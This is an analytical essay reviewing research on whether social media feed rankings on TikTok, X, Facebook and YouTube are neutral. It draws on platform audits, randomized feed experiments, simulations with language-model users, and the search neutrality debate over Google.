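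*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) found a tilt in the opposite direction. In January 2026, the researchers ran four accounts that watched and liked both left-leaning and right-leaning political videos. About 85% of the political videos TikTok then recommended to them were left-leaning, rising later to about 90%. Accounts interested in only one side mostly received videos from that side. Four accounts are very few, and the researchers think the news at the time may explain the result. Still, claims that TikTok favours a party should specify the period and the users they cover.

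The same study found much larger differences between subjects. Accounts interested in one contested subject also watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them. Over fifteen days, the eight accounts interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos. The eight interested in the idea that the earth is flat saw 735 videos about it, the eight interested in vaccines saw 126, and the eight interested in climate change saw 6. Their feeds filled with cooking videos instead. Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, because hashtags about vaccines were roughly as common as those about US politics. If TikTok holds back subjects that attract misinformation, it also holds back accurate videos, since half the climate accounts were interested in videos that support action on climate change.

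### Misinformation

False posts are often novel and upsetting, but Li and Gao dispute that they spread on X because they get more engagement. In their reconstruction of the 2023 algorithm, posts linking to unreliable sites didn't necessarily get more engagement overall. These posts had an advantage because of the additive formula, which lets quick likes make up for missing replies.

Li and Gao measured that advantage against their own alternative ranking, which holds back posts with too few predicted replies and quotes. They showed that unreliable sources get more exposure than under that ranking, but they did not show that these sources get more than in a chronological feed.

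Their assumption that replies take thought may be compatible with Epstein and colleagues' finding that people often reply to posts that conflict with their values, since someone can think hard about a reply to a post she detests. If both are right, giving replies more weight could reduce links to unreliable sites and increase hostile posts at the same time.

### How much do users choose for themselves?

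YouTube's algorithm may deserve less blame than critics once thought. Early studies found that following its recommendations led towards extreme videos. According to Milli and colleagues, later studies found that people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites. Pecher and colleagues cite research that also suggests the algorithm is less to blame, including a large study of YouTube's short videos in which recommendations quickly moved users from politics to entertainment.

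*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that automated accounts with very right-wing histories received more and more far-right recommendations as they kept watching. But these accounts always played the next recommended video, and the researchers had no data on what real people click, so real users may have mostly ignored such recommendations.

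There is also evidence that the most viral posts don't gain the most from ranking. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, posts that nobody had liked lost 88% of their visibility. Posts with low or middling repost rates gained about 75%, while those near the top of the range gained about 34%. Perhaps the most viral posts already reach many people without the algorithm.

In the study of values on X, people followed accounts that suited them fairly well, and the mismatch appeared when the algorithm selected from those accounts' posts. But users' choices also partly depend on the algorithm, because people tend to follow accounts that it has recommended to them.

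### Motives and effects

An audit can show that a feed contains more of something than its baseline, but not why it does. TikTok's tilt towards attacks on Democrats could come from a deliberate decision, from a large supply of gripping attack videos, or from a moderation rule meant for something else. The evidence about Facebook's motives in 2018 comes from leaked memos and interviews, not from recordings of people's feeds.

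Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that outsiders generally can't alter a platform's ranking, can't see most of its data and don't know how the company configured it. They propose experimenting on open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build and run their own feeds. That would help researchers study how ranking works, but not discover what Meta or TikTok intended.

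Audits with automated accounts also can't measure effects on people, because the accounts have no opinions to change. Milli and colleagues surveyed real users and found that the ranked political posts made them think somewhat worse of their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). But users answered right after reading each post. To find out whether such feelings last, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then ask them again.

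## Does changing the ranking change what people think?

Researchers study this question by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them later. They most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. People usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

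### Meta's experiments in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on large experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the normal ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

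Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the new feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

The researchers found no significant effect on people's affective polarization, how far apart they were on policy issues, or what they knew about politics. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes their conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects".

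Two related experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. None of eight measures of the users' attitudes changed. Another team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the news sources those users saw, and polarization stayed the same. But the users knew less about the news, apparently because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources.

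According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had still set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### The emergency measures

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Bagchi and colleagues point out that these changes altered the control group's feed halfway through, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported this. Using separate data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going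 to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in this period.

The size of that drop matters because Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been only about 22%. (If the chronological feed's share is 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1, and 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8.) This correction is probably too large, since the measures seem to have covered only a little over half of the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But a wave of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the drop. Even after the full correction, Facebook's ranking would have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

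Bagchi and colleagues found that, for part of the experiment, the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Nobody knows how the ordinary version would have compared. This limits what the null result on polarization means, but Bagchi and colleagues haven't shown that the result is wrong, because they didn't measure attitudes.

They also note that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could temporarily improve it during the study.

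### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took people out of algorithmic feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also moved people into one. X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. Initially, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to stay on it with those assigned to switch gives the effect of turning the algorithm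 on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed gives the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to ranked feed | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
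| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects in the table are calculated from unrounded figures. The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical person who switched it on would be more conservative than about 55% of those who left it off.

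Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An effect equal and opposite to that of switching it on would have shown up, because this comparison included three times as many people as the other one.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how polarized their feelings were. On those outcomes, the X and Meta experiments agree.

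The opinion shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to test this reliably.

### Why switching off didn't reverse the change

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one chronological and one ranked. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Ranking also raised the share of posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and by entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%, but cut the share by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. The ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as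 Republicans.

Switching to the ranked feed also made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. Participants who instead switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

To test this explanation, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what people who had switched to the ranked feed would see if they switched back. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, partly because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end.

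Results from people who left a platform are consistent with this explanation. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018, their political polarization fell. Deactivation removes both the ranking and the posts from accounts a person follows, whereas a chronological feed keeps those posts.

The researchers infer that the effect persists by comparing two groups that had already chosen different feeds, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like being in control.

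The other gap is that few people changed whom they followed. The share following any conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher, while some opinions moved by more than that. New follows probably do more to explain why the effects last than what caused them. Much of the effect must have come from seven weeks of reading a different feed.

The experiment also covered only one platform in one summer, and X has changed its ranking several times since 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement, since the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative. He says the same kind of ranking could push opinion in a different direction in another country. If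 he is right, X's ranking could have been purpose neutral and still shifted its users' politics, though the experiment can't show what X intended.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the ranking, using a browser extension to re-order participants' "For You" feeds on X as the pages loaded.

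A language model checked each political post for eight features that the researchers consider harmful to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, distrust of other people and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the experiment, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days of normal use, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of its participants. Another added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, about eleven a day on average. Both experiments ran for seven days and had control groups with unchanged feeds.

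People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness moved in the expected directions by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey. The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

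The results are only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the warming lasted. Participants had to use X on a computer and have a feed with at least 5% political content, so people who use X on a phone or mostly avoid politics there might respond less.

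The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In their data, hostile posts got no more engagement than milder political posts, but political posts in general got more than other posts. A platform that ranks for engagement may therefore show more hostility because it shows more politics.

### Five alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer and covered three platforms. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied the five rankings to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from the autumn of 2024 until February 2025.

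Several entries use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would value one post, while 50% of each party would value another. Ranking by average approval in an evenly split audience puts the first post on top, 55% to 50%. A simple bridging rule might score each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic party, which would put the second on top, 50% to 20%.

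The five rankings were:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable and engaging.
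- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position.
- **Add News** inserted articles on topics that interested the user from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

The researchers had planned in advance to pool all five rankings, which together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical treated person would be less polarized than about 51% of the control group. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

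Taken separately, only Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the version of bridging that also demoted toxic posts (0.042) had statistically significant effects. The estimates for the other three rankings were in the same direction, and the differences between rankings were small enough that chance could explain at least some of them.

Time on the site fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. Companies presumably tune their feeds to hold attention, so a loss is expected. The gain on X suggests that its default ranking wasn't the best available even for that purpose.

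The researchers found no significant effect on most of what they measured, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about how much violence the other side supports, and knowledge of the news, even in the Add News group. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes groups. Those rankings added posts from accounts people didn't follow, sometimes in place of posts from accounts they did.

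Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. They found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which would have biased the comparison, but people who stay in such a study for six months may not be typical. The extension also worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on phones, so the effect of changing a whole platform could be larger.

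### How the results fit together

The findings on polarization conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared feeds that the companies already offered, and those feeds differ in several ways whose effects may offset each other. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed mainly the amount of hostile content, so other changes were less likely to offset its effect.

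The effects are also small enough for some experiments to miss. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that switching on X's algorithm changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 standard deviations, and their p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 either way. An effect as large as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found would fit inside that margin, so the X experiment rules out large effects on polarization but not small ones.

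The results also depend on which opinions researchers ask about. Party loyalty and feelings about the other party take years to form, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they are harder to change in a few weeks than views on recent events. For example, a reader may have no firm opinion about a new criminal investigation until she has read twenty posts about it.

Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. According to Iyer, links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, whereas nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political. The X figure covers every kind of political post, not just news links, but a change in ranking probably still affects more political content on X.

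### What a null result from switching off can show

Defenders of ranking algorithms can fairly cite the Meta experiments, because they were large and the academics had the final say over what they published. If Facebook's ranking had been a major cause of polarization, and its effect disappeared once the ranking stopped, three months without it should have reduced polarization at least somewhat.

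But surveys of users can't show that the ranking was neutral. They don't reveal how the rule worked or why the company chose it. The feed was also far from outcome neutral, since Facebook's ranking gave users almost twice as much uncivil content as the chronological feed did. A ranking can greatly change what people read without changing their survey answers.

The null result doesn't show that the ranking had no effect on opinion either. A ranking may lead people to follow accounts that keep influencing them after the ranking is removed, and a study that measured only the removal would miss that influence. Gauthier and colleagues offer evidence that this happens on X. Nobody has tested it on Facebook, so it is only a possible explanation of the Meta results. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* quotes a speaker who similarly cautions that the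 null results don't mean social media never created polarization in the past. The speaker adds that people who want less polarization now shouldn't expect regulating social media to be a simple cure.

Experiments that change the ranking for individual users can also miss effects on everybody. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that they don't capture changes in what people write. If a ranking leads people to write angrier posts, those posts reach both groups' feeds, so comparing the groups can't reveal their effect. Participants in the Meta experiment saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook was still ranking.

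Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate one such collective effect by simulation. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then replaced the ranking in the model with a chronological feed. In every month of the simulation, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. Experiments that survey individuals don't measure this kind of change. However, the simulation keeps the politicians' and outlets' posts fixed, so it can't include how they would respond to a different ranking. It also somewhat exaggerates how separate the audiences were to begin with.

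### How large are these effects?

Both teams that reduced polarization compare their results with long-term trends. Affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-degree reduction with around two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues equate the warming they found with about three years of change.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that feeds caused three years' worth of polarization, or that a better ranking would remove another three years' worth each week. If the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues measured after one week accumulated at a steady rate, the effect would exceed 50 degrees after six months. Stray and colleagues ran their rankings for months and measured an effect of 1.5 degrees. The two studies used different rankings and platforms, but their results suggest that the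 effect arrives early and then levels off.

Other methods of reducing polarization have had larger effects. A review of such experiments that Stray and colleagues cite found an average effect of 5.4 degrees, though mostly from single encounters, such as reading a message, whose effects may fade. A ranking can run indefinitely and reach everyone on a platform. The philosopher Belén Laspra estimates in Science Media Centre Spain that about 54 million American adults say they use X, so a change of one percentage point in their opinions would involve about 540,000 people. The experiments don't show that a change on that scale would happen, since most X users already use the ranked feed.

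### Ranking rules as choices

Researchers used a browser extension to run several other rankings on the same platforms, and people kept using the platforms for about as long as before. The default is one of many possible rankings, which differ in what people see and, slightly, in what they think afterwards. Given these experiments, it would be hard to believe a company that defended its ranking as simply what a feed does when nobody interferes with it.

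The alternatives aren't neutral either. Piccardi and colleagues' ranking demotes posts whose content its designers consider harmful, so it is neither input nor purpose neutral. If someone posts her sincere belief that her party should refuse all compromise on abortion, the post has one of the eight features on the researchers' list. If she makes the case calmly, the post won't be demoted, because demotion requires four features, but the researchers chose that threshold.

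Software that rates posts can also favour things its designers never intended. Stray and colleagues meant to reward nuance, but dropped that part of their formula after finding that it mostly picked out long comments. They also dropped a penalty for profanity because it penalised too many constructive posts. They say that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and that they aim to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

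As an emergency measure after the 2020 election, Facebook ran an alternative ranking for its users. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some employees have said in internal documents and interviews that the company withdrew it because it wanted growth.

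## Would a chronological or user-controlled feed be neutral?

Sorting a feed by time is also an algorithm, and it favours some accounts over others. People who dislike engagement ranking often want platforms to bring back the chronological feed, and some researchers treat it as neutral. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), a simulation study, compares three engagement-based recommenders with a "neutral" one that shows the newest messages first.

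### A newspaper and a friend

Suppose a user follows a newspaper that posts 20 times a day and a friend who posts once. In a chronological feed, about 95% of the posts will be the newspaper's. If the user opens the app once a day and reads the ten newest posts, and the friend is equally likely to post at any hour, the user has about a 48% chance of seeing the friend's post. The chance is higher if the friend posts just before the user usually looks, and may be lower if the friend lives in a distant time zone.

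If the friend posted twice a day, her share would rise to 2 in 22, or 9%, and she would need 20 posts a day to reach half. If the newspaper then doubled its posts to 40, her share would drop to a third. Every account has a reason to post more, but if they all double their output, the shares stay the same and the user has twice as much to scroll through.

Pisani and colleagues, in their simulation of Italian Twitter, also assume that a chronological feed divides attention in proportion to how much each account posts. When they fitted their model to real retweets, visibility rose less than proportionally with posting. So Twitter's ranking probably gave prolific accounts less of an advantage than a chronological feed would have. If visibility rose with the square root of the number of posts, for example, the newspaper would be about 4.5 times as visible as the friend, not 20 times, and would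 fill 82% of the feed.

Now imagine the platform ranks the feed and shows the user four newspaper stories and her friend's post, which gives the friend 20% of the feed. We need a baseline to say whether the platform has favoured the friend. Suppose the newspaper's posts get 30 likes each and the friend's gets 6. The user opens nine of the newspaper's stories and her friend's post each day, but tells a survey that she would like three stories a day and her friend's post.

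| Baseline | Friend's share of the baseline | Amplification ratio if the friend gets 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 4.8% | 4.2 |
| Equal space for each account | 50% | 0.4 |
| Space in proportion to likes | 1% | 20 |
| Space in proportion to the user's clicks | 10% | 2 |
| What the user says she wants | 25% | 0.8 |

The platform gives the friend four times the space she would get in a chronological feed, but less than half of what she would get if it treated accounts equally. No feed can be outcome neutral, with a ratio of 1, against all five baselines.

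Auditors also have trouble finding a neutral baseline. TikTok fills its main feed largely with strangers' videos, so a feed of followed accounts is a poor baseline for it. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts with fixed interests and constructed two baselines. One was the share of videos matching its interests that each account saw before its feed began to adapt, which differed from run to run. The other was a fixed rate for each set of interests. The study compares the feed with the range between the two.

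The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* also disputes the idea of a neutral baseline. It lists the parts of a platform other than ranking that affect what people see, including moderation, search, business rules and suggestions about whom to follow. Most of these still operate when a user switches to a chronological feed. If the platform suggested the newspaper to the user when she joined, the platform is partly responsible for the newspaper's 95%.

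### Whom the other baselines favour

**Random order.** Phillips-Brown's question about the newspaper interview, "randomly among what?", also applies to feeds, and the answer matters a great deal on a platform with spammers. Suppose 990 people post once a day and ten spam accounts post 1,000 times each. If the platform draws posts at random, 91% of what it shows is spam. If it draws an account first and then one of that account's posts, spam falls to 1%, but it rises to just over half if the spammers open another thousand accounts. People who rarely post could reasonably object to the first method. The newspaper could object to the second, since it may have twenty good stories a day but would be drawn no more often than someone who posts once. Users could object to both, because they chose to follow their friends and would mostly see strangers.

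Ranking by popularity favours whoever already has an audience. Early search engines judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Phillips-Brown describes Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum's criticism that pages featuring dominant voices tend to attract more links, so these engines overestimated the relevance of those pages and underestimated the relevance of pages featuring minority voices. Newcomers could object too, because they have not yet had a chance to become popular (the cold-start problem).

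A feed that matches people's clicks favours whatever tempts them at the moment and carries over the effects of earlier rankings. Someone who is trying to give up gambling but still opens betting posts could reasonably object to a feed that treats those clicks as her wishes.

Ranking posts by what users say they want seems fairer to the gambler. But when researchers re-sorted Twitter feeds by users' own answers, the feeds became less angry mainly because they showed fewer posts from the other political side. People who think citizens should see opposing views could object, and so could the people whose posts were left out.

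Users could choose among several rankings or use one supplied by an outside organisation. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users from their personal data. The DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* proposes that lawmakers go further and force social networks to connect with outside services, so that people could use feeds that promote, for example, social dialogue or quality journalism. It suggests doing this by extending an EU rule that currently covers messaging apps.

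A strong argument for user choice is that the person who uses the feed decides what is in it. But it favours people who have the time and knowledge to choose, and it leaves a lot of power with whoever selects the options and sets the default. In the 2023 experiment on X, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed although the chronological one was available. Some of them presumably preferred it and others had never thought about it. A feed without profiling can also be far from neutral, such as a list of the platform's most popular posts, which uses no personal data.

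### A simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a simple social network to see whether the familiar problems of social media would appear without an elaborate ranking algorithm. Its 500 users had profiles based on a survey of American voters, including age, religion, party and interests. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated each user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers.

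Half of each timeline in this network was a crude engagement ranking, because the simulation favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. Larooij and Törnberg's description of the network as having no recommendation algorithm and no engagement optimisation therefore isn't quite accurate.

The problems appeared anyway. On average over five runs, about 92% of follows between partisans stayed within one party (the reported index was −0.84, where −1 would mean that nobody followed anyone from the other side). The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

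They then tried six changes:

- showing strangers' posts newest first
- favouring posts with few reposts
- favouring posts from the other party
- favouring posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned, a kind of bridging
- hiding follower and repost counts
- hiding users' biographies

Chronological order spread attention most evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and 1 if one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203, while the average stayed at 6.9. Popular posts no longer got extra places in the feed, so popularity stopped reinforcing itself. But users followed their own side as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more against a "neutral backdrop", though they didn't test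 this.

The chronological feed was more equal between users, but it tilted further towards partisans. Whether that is an improvement may depend on whether you care more about ordinary people or moderates being heard.

Bridging had almost the opposite effect. It weakened the link between partisanship and influence and raised cross-party follows from about 8% to 13%, but it concentrated attention on a few highly rated posts. Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality somewhat, and the other three changes did little.

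The researchers treat these results as upper bounds, because no real platform would go so far. I doubt that the ranking results are upper bounds, because the changes to ranking affected only the five posts from strangers. The other five still came from followed accounts. Their chronological feed also included posts from strangers, unlike the one people usually ask for.

It is also hard to know how far to trust simulated people. A language model playing a Republican may be more consistently Republican than most real ones. Two other models produced the same broad patterns in the basic network, but they could have the same fault. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. It showed posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and tested ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Adding news to their feeds had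 effects in the same direction as in a comparable experiment on people, and of similar size for the amount of news added. But predicting whether someone will engage with a news story is much easier than predicting how a network of followers will grow. Pisani and colleagues say that checking whole societies of simulated users against real collective behaviour is still an unsolved problem.

In Pisani and colleagues' own model, the chronological feed did better, making audiences overlap more. Both simulations may be right, since theirs measured shared audiences and the other counted follows across party lines. They also found a ranking that reduced segregation without losing engagement, but its improvements in diversity and segregation were only about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's.

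The answer may also depend on the kind of platform. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated chronological and popularity ranking on four networks, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. It argues that a network's structure determines whether the choice of ranking can affect information quality.

### The dispute over search neutrality

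People had much the same argument earlier about search engines. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site, dropped from the top three results to positions in the 70s, though it still ranked highly on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, began campaigning for "search neutrality", which they defined in 2009 as the principle that search results should be based on relevance and not skewed for commercial gain.

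The law professor James Grimmelmann was the best-known critic of search neutrality. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), he examined eight meanings that campaigners had given the term and argued that none would lead to sensible regulation. If neutrality means treating all websites alike, it defeats the purpose of a search engine. If it means returning the objectively correct results, somebody has to decide what those are, but search always involves guessing what different users want.

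*Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”* (Goldman, 2011) quotes Grimmelmann asking why it should matter that Yahoo liked Foundem, since Yahoo could have been the one that was wrong. This is the baseline problem again, because the Raffs were using Yahoo's ranking as the comparison, and that ranking was just another company's opinion. Grimmelmann also argues that people who want Google to show users views that differ from the users' own aren't asking for neutrality, because they are claiming to know which results are correct. He could say the same to anyone who objects that a feed based on users' stated wishes leaves out the other side.

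In a 2012 article for the Open Rights Group, *Would the Real Search Neutrality Please Stand Up*, the Raffs replied that Google was attacking a version of neutrality that nobody held. They accepted that there is often no right answer and that no two search engines will agree. They complained that Google systematically promoted its own services and demoted their rivals, and had a financial reason to do so.

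I think both Grimmelmann and the Raffs were right, and Phillips-Brown's distinction between two kinds of value helps explain why. Suppose one page explains in detail how hurricanes form and another mostly tells the story of Hurricane Katrina. For a child who is just curious about hurricanes, relevance doesn't settle which page should come first, so some other value has to. Phillips-Brown says that such a value *complements* relevance. If a company puts its own page above a more relevant one, its financial interest *overrides* relevance. Every search engine needs some complementary value, which is why Grimmelmann could find no neutral ranking. But no search engine has to let its owner's interests override relevance, so his argument doesn't refute the Raffs' complaint.

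US and EU regulators have treated search neutrality differently. Crane (2014) writes that it was "stillborn" in US antitrust law on January 3, 2013, when the Federal Trade Commission settled with Google. The EU fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), then found that Google Search ranks Google's own shopping, flight, hotel and other services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports that the Commission fined Google €460 million for this breach and dated it from March 2024.

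The Commission could reach this finding without a neutral results page because it compared services that do the same job but have different owners. A similar rule for feeds could stop a platform from boosting its own products or its owner's posts, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how much space recipes should get compared with rumours.

### Is a simple, public rule neutral enough?

The best defence of the chronological feed is that its tilt is harmless because nobody can steer it. Anyone can check the order against the times on the posts. A company can't quietly demote a political party, because missing or misplaced posts would be easy to notice. A user who sees too much of the newspaper can mute it. Under engagement ranking, by contrast, a company can change a weight overnight and most users will never know.

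The usual objection is that people exploit rules they can read. In a blog post with the same title as his chapter, Grimmelmann (2011) warned that spammers would love it if Google had to use a uniform and fully transparent algorithm. *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, by Matt Cutts, quotes Grimmelmann's conclusion that web users rely on intermediaries to defend them from manipulative site owners. Cutts worked on search at Google, so he was defending his employer's discretion, but the problem is real, since spammers could flood the lottery.

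The objection is weaker for a feed that contains only accounts the user follows. A spammer can post a thousand times a day, but only his followers will see the posts, and they can unfollow him. Once a feed includes accounts the user doesn't follow, the user loses this protection and somebody has to filter the posts. So a chronological feed is hard for anyone to steer if the user also chooses which accounts appear in it.

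Such a feed is input neutral in how it sorts posts, though the platform's moderators may still remove some because of their content. It is also partly purpose neutral, because a company can't use a fixed rule to target different content each week. But someone can still choose the rule because of the content it is known to favour. If one party's supporters post far more than the other's, a platform owner who sides with that party might adopt a chronological feed to give its posts an advantage. Letting each user choose the rule removes most of this worry. Users will probably favour some content on purpose, but nobody expects them to be neutral about what they read.

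A simple or user-controlled feed is guaranteed to be outcome neutral only if the baseline is that same feed. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, Facebook's chronological feed showed users more content from untrustworthy sources than the default algorithmic feed did, but also more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Whether one welcomes that change depends on which kinds of post one counts.

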